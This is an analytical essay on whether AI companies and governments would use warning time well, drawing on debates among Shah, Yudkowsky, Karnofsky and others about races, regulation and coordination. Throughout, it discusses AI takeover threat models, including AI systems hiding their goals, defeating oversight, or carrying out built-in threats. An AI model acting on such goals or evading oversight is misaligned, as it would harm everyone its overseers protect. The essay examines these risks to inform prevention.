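# Would AI companies and governments use time and warning well? Institutional competence as a source of disagreement about AI risk

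## What it means to use time and warning well

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence agree more about what could go wrong than about how likely it is. Many of them worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems far more capable than people act on goals their developers never intended and gain control that nobody can reverse. Some researchers think this is very likely if AI development continues roughly as it is now, while others take the risk seriously but see a real chance of avoiding it. The disagreement is partly technical, about how such systems will behave, and partly about what AI companies and governments would do with whatever time and warning they get. This second subject is usually called civilizational adequacy, meaning how far companies, governments and the wider society do what a problem requires.

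Suppose strong evidence convinced everyone that AI capable of takeover was five years away. One person expects companies and governments to respond with crash research programmes, inspectors in data centres and a treaty between the great powers. Another expects four years of hearings and then a panic. They agree on the date and might agree on all of the science, but they differ in their institutional forecast, which is a person's expectation of how well companies and governments will use the time and warning they get.

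In ordinary life too, people can have enough time to fix a problem and still fail to fix it. For example, a surveyor might write to the eight owners of a block of flats to say that their shared roof will last five more winters, when a roofer needs only three weeks to fix it. The roof could still leak in the sixth winter because nobody opened the letter, because the owners hired someone who patched the wrong slope, because the ground-floor owners refused to sign, or because everyone agreed that the roof mattered but chose to spend their money on new kitchens.

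How well AI companies and governments use time and warning is a separate question from takeoff speed and technical difficulty. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Technical difficulty is how much skilled work, time and caution it takes to make very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for a fast takeoff partly from the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In Go, AI can play unlimited practice games, and the result measures success exactly. Most human work offers neither advantage, so the example shows that the human-level stage can be short, but not that it must be.

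Matthew Barnett and Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, differed on whether a slower takeoff would by itself bring more oversight. In the 2022 discussion thread that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Barnett asked alignment researchers (people who work on making AI do what its developers intend) how their work would change if they learned that takeoff would go half as fast as they thought. He said he would expect much more oversight, since people would have longer to adjust. Shah replied that halving the peak rate of an economic explosion would change nothing for him, because everything relevant would have happened before the peak. He saw going slowly as something people would have to organise, so if growth stayed too slow to count as an explosion at all, he would want to work out how people were going to hold back with so much obvious value within reach, and then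 apply the same methods to oversight.

In discussions of AI risk, a crux is a claim that would noticeably change your estimate of the risk if you changed your mind about it. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, a request to readers of the web forum LessWrong, uses a stricter definition. A claim counts only if you think it is at least 5% likely to be true and at least 5% likely to be false, and if your estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe differs by at least 5% depending on whether the claim is true.

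Suppose one person gives even odds that governments would enforce a halt (a stop to building more capable general AI) after a clear warning. She puts the chance of takeover at 10% if they would and 40% if they wouldn't, so her overall estimate is 25%, and learning the answer would move it 15 points up or down. A second person accepts both of her conditional figures but is 98% sure that governments wouldn't enforce a halt, so his estimate is just over 39%. They disagree only about what governments would do, yet under the strict definition this question is a crux for her and not for him, because he sees less than a 5% chance that he is wrong. The looser sense of "crux" works better for comparing people.

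### The questions in the 2022 thread

MIRI is a non-profit research group whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is probably the best-known pessimist about AI. In late 2021 it hosted a series of long written conversations between researchers who disagreed. The last, between Shah and Yudkowsky, appeared on 28 February 2022, and the discussion thread opened the same day. The announcement on a sister forum, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, listed five researchers who would take questions in a personal capacity, including Shah, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI.

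Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong team member who posts as Raemon, wrote on the site that a major crux about AI strategy seemed to him to depend on the question "is civilization generally adequate or not?" He normally called this "civilizational adequacy", but suspected that the phrase had a narrower technical meaning than he wanted, so he broke the question into smaller ones. Shah answered them but doubted that this was the main crux.

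- Would the major AI organisations realise that AI might end the world, and have any process at all for handling that? Clearly yes, Shah thought, since they already had safety teams working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). He was more than 95% confident of the same for the biggest technology companies, and said "probably yes" for Chinese organisations that became major developers. Arnold later added a follow-up to the question: how sufficient would those processes be?
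- Would government regulation make things better or worse? Better, mainly because it is hard to do worse than no regulation at all. Shah did not expect the rules to be well thought out. But companies trade speed against safety, and even rules picked at random seemed unlikely to make them faster. He left military races out of this answer. With those included he leaned towards net harm, and called that view very unstable.
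- How quickly would the field absorb promising advances, whether in capability or in safety? Grand theories turn over in two to ten years, on Shah's account, and a simple technical improvement spreads in anything from a week to a year.
- How many intelligent, sensible people were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the board)? Shah declined to judge who was sensible. He put the equivalent of 300 full-time people in or near AI safety, and 1,000 on AGI more generally.

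Arnold also asked what would change Shah's mind. Shah wanted a theory that predicts how societies respond to problems in general, including those that never make headlines. It would have to account for the response to COVID, but also for seat-belt rules, how property taxes are set and why knives are barely regulated. That standard is demanding, and I think it is useful, since anyone can find one public failure or success that fits their pessimism or optimism.

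Arnold wasn't satisfied with his own phrasing, and Shah's answers suggest why. Shah is confident that companies will see the danger but has low expectations of how well anybody will write the rules, so no single grade for "civilization" captures both views.

### Four parts of the forecast

An institutional forecast has at least four parts: whether decision-makers would notice the danger in time, whether they would be competent enough to respond in ways that would help, whether they would coordinate with rivals, and whether they would be willing to accept the sacrifices of slowing down. In governments, that willingness is called political will.

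Noticing the danger is the part with the most direct evidence in its favour, but it is easy to overrate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepMind staff including company co-founder Shane Legg, acknowledges in its abstract that AGI "presents significant risks". But views within a company differ. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Shah described the company as so large and varied in its opinions that he had no good picture of how its mood had changed; people concerned about existential risk were one group among others. A safety team can see a danger that the executive who sets the launch date does not. In the 2022 thread, when one reader suggested that a 5% chance of everyone dying was already reason enough for global coordination, a participant replied that caring about the risk at all is an indispensable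 but small step.

An agency might notice the danger and publish an accurate report on it, but have no engineers, no foreign partners and no power to delay anything. A company might be competent, with excellent engineers and well-tested controls, but have managers who regard takeover as science fiction and will not give up a month of sales over it. It would be more troubling if the company believed its own safety team and still launched on schedule because a competitor was going to launch in the spring.

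A government that is willing to act can still regulate the wrong thing. A plausible example, from Shah's reply to Arnold, is a rule that forces companies to do their research in the open or weakens their hold on trade secrets. A government might pass such a law in good faith and accept a real economic cost for it. But the law would help laggards catch up sooner, which would reduce the leading developer's lead time, the period it can spend on safety before a competitor catches up.

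Coordination can also succeed while the rest fails. Every large developer might sign the same standard, submit to the same inspections and keep its word, but the standard might cover offensive language and not AI systems that hide their goals. In the more familiar reverse case, two companies would each gladly slow down if the other did, but neither can check whether the other has.

One reader who replied to *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* described a failure of coordination that involves no technical failure. A country without nuclear weapons wants to deter attack, so it downloads a superintelligent AI system that anyone can copy and adapts it to threaten everyone else if the country is ever destroyed. Diplomacy breaks down, somebody attacks, and the system carries out the threat as designed.

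The parts depend on one another. Rivals, for example, have to notice the same danger before they can agree about it. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Arnold asked whether he had meant it partly to discourage races, since rivals have less reason to race against a project whose aim is visibly fair to everyone. Yudkowsky said yes, but he no longer expected that to work, because the proposal cannot stop a race between projects if at most one of them can understand the problem it solves.

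The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses different categories in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He names three "security factors": safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely; risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast the dangers; and capability restraint, the ability to hold back from development that would cross a dangerous threshold. Risk evaluation is close to noticing, and safety progress covers much of competence. A failure of capability restraint could mean that a government is unwilling to slow down, or that it is willing but cannot get its rival to join. The difference matters here because a frightening incident might change the mind of an unwilling government, while a willing one needs some means of verification.

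### Adequate for what?

Carlsmith distinguishes the "problem profile", the technical facts that make the problem easy or hard, from the "competence profile", a civilization's capacity to respond to a given version of the problem. Judging whether institutions are adequate therefore requires specifying which version of the problem they face.

In the earlier example of five years, institutions might waste three on late starts, false leads and quarrels, leaving two for careful work. If making the AI safe takes eighteen months, they finish with six months to spare. If it takes four years, they fail, though institutions that wasted only one year would just manage. If it takes fifteen years, even using all five well would not be enough. Only more time would help, gained through a halt or a controlled slowdown, in which development continues at a deliberately limited pace under agreed rules. So as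 the problem gets harder, the forecast depends less on how well companies run their safety teams and more on whether anyone will halt or slow development.

Shah's answer to Arnold had the same structure. He wrote that oversight of an AI in training has to reach some unknown strength before the AI does what its overseers intended. The risk depends mainly on whether the people training powerful systems have oversight above that level. Better technical methods raise the level they can achieve, and more adequate institutions help too. On this model, two people can hold identical views of Google or the US government and still reach very different estimates of the risk, because they disagree about how strong the oversight has to be.

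The kind of difficulty matters as well as the amount. Another participant in the thread asked whether alignment is hard like writing a secure operating system that works on the first try, or hard like the engineering and logistics of the Manhattan Project. Governments have solved some problems of the second kind with money and management. The first kind requires patience because the first mistake can have serious consequences, and a large budget with a deadline may do harm.

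The difficulty of alignment also determines how many people must behave well. In Shah's usual story of success, researchers find a way to align AI systems that costs little compared with building them, nearly everybody adopts it, and some regulation deals with those who don't. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that such a method is magic and will not arrive in time. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, considered what happens if nearly everyone builds well-behaved AI but one secret military laboratory accidentally builds a misaligned system. If the well-behaved systems can contain it, ordinary, imperfect regulation may be enough. If it can defeat all of them, as Byrnes understood Yudkowsky to believe, the world needs either permanent perfect compliance, which no regulator has ever achieved, or some drastic action by whoever first has a safe system. Shah agreed that this was a moderately important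 crux, but he thought it mattered less than whether aligning highly capable AI is extremely difficult.

Institutions can also become less adequate without getting any worse, because technology advances. A commenter on *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, another forum post, describes society's sanity and its technological capability as two curves that cross, and suggests that every major new technology has raised this worry, from machine guns around 1910 to nuclear weapons. The commenter concludes that the crossing should not change any decision, because the people who build the tools are not the ones who worry about them, and the builders cannot be stopped. But that last claim is a very confident forecast about institutions, and anyone who doubted it would still have decisions to make.

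### Pessimists and moderates

Here, a pessimist is someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely on anything like the present course. Yudkowsky is the standard example. In his 2022 reply to Arnold about races, he gave no probability, but he wrote that if "there were any possibility of surviving the first AGI built", it would be nice to have projects that promised not to seize the future for themselves. Read literally, that hypothetical wording puts the chance of catastrophe very close to 100%.

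A moderate takes AI takeover seriously but thinks there is a real chance of avoiding it on roughly the present course. Shah is an example. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that he partially endorsed the arguments for expecting AI to be safe by default. In the 2022 thread, he was asked for the year by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving and the probability of doom if it arrived that year, and he answered "2030, 20%". The 20% assumes an early arrival, with less time to prepare than he thought likely, so it may not be his overall estimate. A 20% chance of catastrophe is hardly reassuring, and it looks moderate only beside Yudkowsky's view. Shah's and Yudkowsky's estimates each combine a technical judgement with a forecast about institutions, and neither man said when giving his estimate how much each part contributed.

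## The case for expecting institutions to fail

Yudkowsky's low expectations of companies and governments rest on a general theory of why societies leave known problems unsolved. He published it in 2017 as a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, which takes most of its examples from medicine, science and finance. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks whether someone with no professional standing could ever be confident that the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake, and decides that he could. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he explains that he watched economists argue and sided with those whose arguments and short-term predictions looked better. He didn't work out a better monetary policy himself, and choosing between economists takes far less work than becoming one. Pessimism about AI institutions often depends on the same kind of judgement by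 people who have never run a large company or a government.

### Why known faults survive

The book's longest example is about babies who can't digest food and need nutrition through a vein. For decades US hospitals gave them a formula in which all the fat came from soybean oil, and many developed liver damage. Yudkowsky quotes a trial in which 12 of 49 babies on soybean oil died and six needed a liver transplant, compared with three deaths and one transplant among 42 babies who switched to fish oil. In 2012 only one American hospital could supply the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. By 2016 a doctor could apply for a special permit to use it, but only for a baby who already had liver damage.

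Nobody involved wanted to harm babies, so Yudkowsky looks for the causes in how the system works. Sometimes the people who decide don't benefit from fixing the problem, sometimes they can't get the knowledge they need, though somebody else has it, and sometimes everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave on their own.

A large trial might have settled the argument about soybean oil, but the people who could have run one had little to gain, because journals and universities give much more credit for reporting a discovery first than for confirming it. Doctors who used an unapproved formula risked dismissal, and hospitals that kept them on risked lawsuits.

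An AI executive who delays a product to make it safer is in a similar position, because his company loses the sales while everyone alive shares the reduction in risk. A regulator who delays it will hear from angry customers and investors, and will get no credit if the delay prevents a disaster. If companies race instead, the winner keeps most of the profit while the whole world shares the danger. The comparison with the babies is not exact, since a takeover would also harm the executive and his children. But to make a fortune, he might still accept a risk that the other people exposed to it would refuse.

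Knowledge can fail to reach a decision-maker even when the person who has it is honest and eager to share it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from economics, the used-car market. A sound car is worth $10,000, but a buyer can't tell whether it has a hidden fault, and every seller will say it doesn't. So the buyer offers $8,000. Some owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, the average car on the market gets worse, and buyers lower their offers again. People who knew about the soybean oil faced the same problem. Their explanation involved how the body converts one fat into another, few listeners could check it, and many other people were demanding attention for their own causes.

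An AI company's chief executive might hear from the safety team that a model is dangerous and from the product team that it's fine, and lack the expertise to tell who is right. A regulator usually knows even less, and learns much of what it knows from companies that would call their models safe whether or not they were. And a company that has slowed down can't easily prove it, so its rivals doubt the announcement.

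Yudkowsky puts most weight on arrangements that nobody can escape by acting alone. Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, had no way for buyers and sellers to rate each other. Suppose a new site with ratings would suit everyone better. The first seller to move would find no buyers there, and the first buyer would find no sellers, so everyone stays on Craigslist. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Yudkowsky calls such an equilibrium inferior when a better arrangement would also be stable once people reached it.

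A company that wanted to put safety first could get stuck this way because of its investors. Young companies raise money in rounds, and Yudkowsky imagines investors who turn down good blonde founders because they expect the next round's investors to insist on red hair. None of them has to believe hair colour matters. Investors might likewise admire an AI company's caution in private but avoid the company because they expect later investors to prefer speed. Governments have a similar problem. Politicians avoid subjects that journalists would consider it a blunder to raise, and journalists learn which subjects those are partly from what serious politicians avoid. An official who thought AI takeover was a real danger might keep quiet for as long as her colleagues did.

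Whether a race between AI companies fits this pattern depends on what each would do if it knew the other would slow down. Suppose two companies each get a made-up score of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down while its rival races gets 0. If racing against a slower rival is worth only 2, because winning doesn't make up for the added danger, then slowing down together is stable, and each company should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If racing against a slower rival is worth 4, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer 3 to 1. A reliable way to check on each other might be enough in the first case, but in the second the companies also need someone to punish cheating.

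### What an adequate AI project would need

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, described what a developer would need in order to build AGI without disaster. He wrote the document in 2017. MIRI staff wanted for years to release it but never managed a rewrite they were happy with, so in 2022 they put out the draft almost as it stood. The dimensions are:

- trustworthy command, meaning that the people who control the project, legally and in practice, would use it responsibly;
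- research closure, the ability to keep discoveries private;
- strong operational security, so that spies and thieves can't take the work;
- commitment to the common good, ahead of the profit or power of any one group;
- a security mindset about alignment, the habit of looking for ways a design could fail before relying on it;
- enough resources for the job.

A project can score token, improving, adequate, excellent or unrealistic on each dimension. Rob Bensinger, who published the document for MIRI, says Yudkowsky thinks strength on one dimension doesn't make up for weakness on another. A project has a real chance of success if it is adequate on all six, and almost none if it falls short on any. For example, a company with brilliant alignment researchers and poor security could lose its work to a thief who has no interest in alignment.

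Replying to readers of Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger quoted a 2017 summary of MIRI's strategy that described an adequate project in more detail. Such a project would have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers could explain which problems each part of the system was solving, and would make only changes that kept the system understandable. They would also give it only as much ability as it needed for the limited job of ending the period in which somebody else's AGI could destroy the world. In 2017, MIRI did not believe any project met all these conditions, though it saw various ways one could.

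Some of these requirements make others harder to check. If a project publishes little and answers to a small group of leaders, outsiders have few ways to find out whether those leaders deserve trust. This is the used-car problem again, because a reckless project would also describe its leaders as responsible.

Engineers meet very demanding standards in other fields. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* is by a physicist who spent six years at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and electronics that had to work inside the sun's corona. The essay treats the comparison as an indictment of OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI. But missile engineers know what each component is for and can say in advance what it should do. MIRI was asking for the same understanding of a machine that thinks, and good management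 can't supply that understanding if the science doesn't exist.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is asking only for a strategy with a significant chance of leaving any survivors, and that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. A field normally learns those ideas through decades of mistakes, and Yudkowsky holds institutions to a high standard because he doesn't expect them to have that long.

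### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues against counting on companies and governments to do better once the danger is obvious. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so they see only other people trying to look calm.

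A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could explain away every sign of its approach. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess took less general intelligence than some of them had supposed. Even the people developing a technology can badly misjudge how soon it will work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

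Yudkowsky also suggests a test of whether uncertainty about dates is what holds someone back. The person imagines that everyone on Earth puts the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50% and agrees on what people should do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, the person is really worried about standing out, and better forecasts won't remove that worry.

However, expert opinion has moved without an alarm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that many, though not all, of the AI researchers he trusts most had shifted towards "maybe we should start worrying" as the methods behind modern AI succeeded at more and more tasks. Yudkowsky's prediction that prestigious heads of AI research groups would keep publicly dismissing the danger until very near the end now looks too simple, since DeepMind staff, including a co-founder, have written that AGI presents significant risks.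 His broader point still holds, because a researcher can worry for years before her employer or government changes course.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky describes what he calls the law of continued failure. He imagines a country that secures all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords and then suffers a leak of a hundred million of them. He expects the country to go on failing rather than build a proper system, because a country competent enough to respond well would have been competent enough not to use such passwords. He makes an exception for institutions that already do most of the important things right and go wrong at only one or two steps.

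In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite NASA as an institution that was close enough to competence to learn from a disaster. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven spacecraft that NASA later sent to land on the moon made it there. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers can't trace the fault like this, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that the mercury is poisoning them. The two writers doubt that a shock would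 fix this, and point out that risky virus research continued after COVID-19.

Apollo 1 also shows a difficulty with the law of continued failure. Using pure oxygen in a cabin with flammable materials was a serious mistake, and someone who applied the law the day after the fire might have concluded that NASA would never reach the moon. The exception for nearly competent institutions resolves this difficulty only if observers can recognise such institutions before they recover. Otherwise people can use the law to explain any failure afterwards, but not to predict what AI companies will do.

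### Three premises and their weak points

Yudkowsky's case amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Companies and governments fail at many problems that are easier than AI.
2. AI is harder for them, because profit favours speed and the danger is abstract.
3. Nothing in view will make them much better in time.

The failures in Yudkowsky's book are real, but he chose them because they are failures. A theory that explains only cases like the soybean oil leaves out most of what institutions do, so Shah's demand in the 2022 thread for a theory that also predicts dull matters such as seat-belt rules is a good reply to the first premise. In the same exchange, Shah called civilization "pretty pathetic" compared with what it could accomplish, and complained about crazy incentives and about minorities with the power to block good ideas. But he added that the world still runs mostly smoothly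 and that most people do reasonable things under the constraints they face.

*Inadequate Equilibria* does offer a partial theory of when institutions succeed. By its logic, a society should solve a problem when the people in charge suffer if they fail, can see their results and don't have to wait for others to move first. Anaesthesia fits well, because patients often sued when something went wrong and usually knew which anaesthetist to blame. In the 1950s anaesthesia killed between one and ten patients in every 10,000, and the rate barely changed for more than two decades. After anaesthetists adopted better monitoring standards in the 1980s, the rate fell to less than a hundredth of its former level. Seat belts fit too, since road deaths are easy to count and a legal requirement applies to every carmaker at once.

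Such cases are much easier to fit into the theory when you already know how they turned out. Yudkowsky admits that it takes sleight of hand to count cognitive bias as missing knowledge. A fairer test would be to grade a long list of public problems by his three causes, without looking up what happened, and count how many outcomes the grades predicted.

Yudkowsky himself warns against applying the theory too freely. Parental indifference would also explain why babies were given the soybean oil formula, but some parents drove for hours every month to collect the better formula from Boston. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he describes medical competence as so variable that he checks each case separately, and he writes that seeing the same thing wherever you look "is the same as being blind." By that standard, a hospital's failures are only weak evidence about an AI company, and predictions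 about the company should rest mostly on study of the company itself.

The second premise is well supported, because regulators have no yearly count of AI takeovers to reduce and nobody could sue after one. But Yudkowsky's main example of a bad regulator is a drug regulator that was too slow to allow something new. An equally slow AI regulator would delay dangerous models along with useful ones, which a pessimist might welcome. Shah made a similar point when he doubted that even random rules would make companies faster. A pessimist can reply that drug companies need permission before they sell a drug, while AI companies mostly need no permission to train a new model. An AI regulator would need comparable powers before it could fail in the same way.

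AI might also be easier to control than medicine in one respect. Thousands of hospitals treat patients, but advanced computer chips depend on a single manufacturer of lithography machines, which print the circuits. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that governments would need an effort on the scale of the Second World War to gain much time, and that they would come nowhere near it. After the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out how narrow the supply chain was, Yudkowsky allowed that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to lock down AI chips.

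As for the third premise, even the institutions in Yudkowsky's book sometimes improve. Infections from tubes in patients' large veins once killed about 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist could prevent at least half of the infections. Hospitals neglected such precautions for many years, but infections fell by 43% nationwide when more hospitals adopted them. A law that tied federal payments to reducing infections probably helped. Yudkowsky also wrote that very few hospitals published their patients' outcomes, because none would gain by going first. A reader replied that a public website had been comparing hospitals for several years, largely through the efforts of the Obama administration. The government had published all the hospitals' figures together, so none had to go first.

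Another reader raised the replication crisis, in which scientists discovered that many published findings didn't hold up when other teams repeated the work. Researchers organised against bad research practices in their own field, in their own time, before any major funder supported them. Yudkowsky's account of academic incentives suggests that they would have stayed quiet.

His theory also allows for sudden improvement. He explains the rapid acceptance of same-sex marriage in American politics by supposing that private opinion had been shifting for years while politicians still thought it dangerous to voice support. Once a few did so without being punished, others quickly followed. Worry about AI could become public in the same way. Yudkowsky reported in 2017 that he often heard from AI researchers who were concerned about AGI but didn't dare say so openly.

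However, the third premise is only that institutions won't improve in time, and most of these improvements were slow. The death rate from anaesthesia, for example, stayed the same for over twenty years. Someone who expects AGI within five years could accept all these examples and still be pessimistic, while someone who expects it in thirty could reasonably find them reassuring.

Yudkowsky's own pessimism rests mainly on technical difficulties rather than on institutional failure, as he said when asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He added that even if coordination improved vastly, a handful of cooperating projects couldn't stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. He said a handful of major governments couldn't either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

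That answer still includes a forecast about institutions, because it assumes that governments won't jointly prevent everyone from building AGI. But Bensinger has argued that the case needs only weak claims about society, such as that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Suppose each of the fifty has a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold back is about 8%. If only three companies had the ability, it would be about 86%. So a pessimist can think quite well of any particular company and still expect disaster if enough companies get the chance. Governments have some influence over how many do.

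## The case for expecting a good enough response

Few of the people who are more hopeful than Yudkowsky think highly of companies and governments. Their reasons for hope differ, so a good reply to one reason may not answer the others.

### A late but strong reaction

In early 2020, many readers of LessWrong shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of institutions and expected the coronavirus to spread almost unchecked. On 1 March, the cryptographer Wei Dai predicted it would eventually kill between 190 and 760 million people. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks), tried to explain why the first months had gone less badly than that. He agreed that governments had prepared poorly and started late, but thought he and others had underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was close. For example, behavioural scientists advising the British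 government had been almost certain that people wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, but most people did.

Martin called this reaction the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a mock-Latin motto from a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to". He defined it as a short-term aversion to danger in both governments and individuals that is stronger than many pessimists expected but fades when the threat stops being imminent.

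During the Covid pandemic, people stayed at home and governments tightened the rules when cases rose, and both relaxed when cases fell. Without any response, each infected person would have infected three or four others. In the United States, which had no coordinated national response, the figure hovered around one. Planned measures could lower it further. European lockdowns brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan got it to 0.4.

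In Martin's scenario for AI, the warning signs grow slightly every day for a couple of years. Safety researchers raise the alarm, but hardly anyone listens. Nobody learns from smaller disasters, and officials announce that there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development, either right before the crisis or right after it is too late to help. So a little warning could matter a great deal, even to institutions that would waste nearly all of it. This directly challenges Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, because in Martin's account governments became forceful without first becoming competent.

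Martin acknowledged that a forceful reaction is not always enough. The same reaction would have suppressed a virus that spread half as easily but failed against one that spread more than twice as easily. He also suspected that people might react less strongly to an unprecedented danger, since they have old instincts about disease but none about machines.

One reader of Martin's essay objected that people who stayed at home protected themselves. An AI company that stops training a model benefits much less if its rivals continue. A thermostat-like response also depends on measuring the danger. In 2020 anyone could look up how many people had gone into hospital that day, but there is no comparable figure for an AI system that hides its goals. Such a response also starts only after things have gone wrong, which is a bad way to manage a danger that might not allow a second attempt.

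Another reader argued that a panic would come when developers were already so close to superintelligence that better algorithms could soon get them there despite a ban. He thought such a ban would work for several years at most. Long before the pandemic, Wei Dai had made a similar prediction of "a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites to slow down AI progress", probably too late to make a difference. Martin and Wei Dai foresee nearly the same events and disagree mainly about the timing. If making AI safe took eighteen months, a ban that worked for several years would be more than long enough.

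A third reader suggested that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever policies are already circulating in prestigious places. If so, how much a late reaction helps depends on whether someone has already drafted a sensible policy. Two months after publishing, Martin reported that his main conclusions looked mostly unchanged.

Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, set out a more general argument for hope while he was running MIRI. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman and said he didn't endorse it himself. The argument is that AI will probably show visible signs before it becomes dangerous, since progress in fields such as vision and speech has mostly been smooth. If leaders see the signs, they will probably take safety measures, as they did with asteroids. If they take safety measures, things will go fine, because leaders can find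 good experts by simple methods such as looking for Nobel laureates, and because early AI systems can help solve the safety problems of later ones.

Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of no visible signs at more than 10%, thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short. He pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered the question in his original title with "probably not".

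Another part of the argument was that selfishness favours reducing AI risk in a way that it doesn't favour cutting carbon emissions. A commenter called this obviously false, on the grounds that the incentives are misaligned in the same way in both cases. Whether it is true probably depends on who is paying. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Martin quotes, imagined a United States that cared only about its own 300 million people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save three million of them on average, which is worth $30 trillion if a life is worth $10 million. If it can reduce the risk by acting alone, a country that size has a selfish reason to pay for safety even if nobody else does, and a much stronger one than a company with a few thousand employees has.

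The early steps of the argument look stronger now than they did in 2013. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, a February 2026 Pew poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and most heads of leading Western AI companies have publicly called AI takeover a real concern. So many people have seen the signs, but it is much less clear whether anyone will take adequate measures.

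### Getting by with little competence

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, expects society to handle AI badly but thinks this may not be fatal. The title of his *Success without dignity* (2023) alludes to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people with almost no hope of survival should at least try to die with dignity. Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding AI takeover at more than 10% even if the groups working specifically on that risk hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. His estimate is an argument against near-certainty, though someone could accept it and still think takeover 85% likely. Karnofsky said he didn't mean to make anyone relax.

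On his hopeful path, developers first build AI systems of roughly human ability that do what people intend. He thought this might be easy or might be extremely hard. Companies would have commercial reasons to try, such as avoiding lawsuits, and they might get far with fairly crude methods, such as training some AI systems to look for faults in others. If well-behaved systems then greatly outnumbered badly behaved ones, people could use the well-behaved ones to do alignment research, demonstrate dangers to governments and monitor other developers.

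Karnofsky wrote that most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, "look - from up close - like dumpster fires". He expected some people at AI companies to be incompetent and reckless, and regulators to write rules that companies could game. But flawed measures can still reduce the risk. He is not much more optimistic than Yudkowsky about how institutions will behave, and disagrees with him mainly about how well they need to behave.

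He granted that critics had plausible objections. AI systems might surpass human ability before anyone could use the human-level ones. Even human-level systems might be hard to build without giving them ambitious goals of their own. Or a few hostile systems might be able to cause a catastrophe however many friendly ones opposed them. He thought each of these less than 50% likely. But if each has a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, and any one would ruin the plan, the plan has only about a 22% chance of surviving all three. The objections probably overlap, which would raise that chance somewhat. He was also reassured that the models of 2023 had received only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for results. He guessed that developers would come to use more of it, which he thought would make things worse, and they have since done so.

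Karnofsky also argued that we should expect luck by default, because takeover is a specific event and anyone who calls it nearly certain should have to prove it. In a reply to *Success without dignity*, one reader answered that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight. The reader cited social media companies, which made few efforts to prevent potential harm to society, and the food industry, which did little about obesity. The reader thought a good outcome would require solving massive coordination problems, which seldom happens by luck. Both arguments concern what to expect before looking at the evidence, and the same reader admitted that arguments about technical difficulty and takeoff speed should count for far more.

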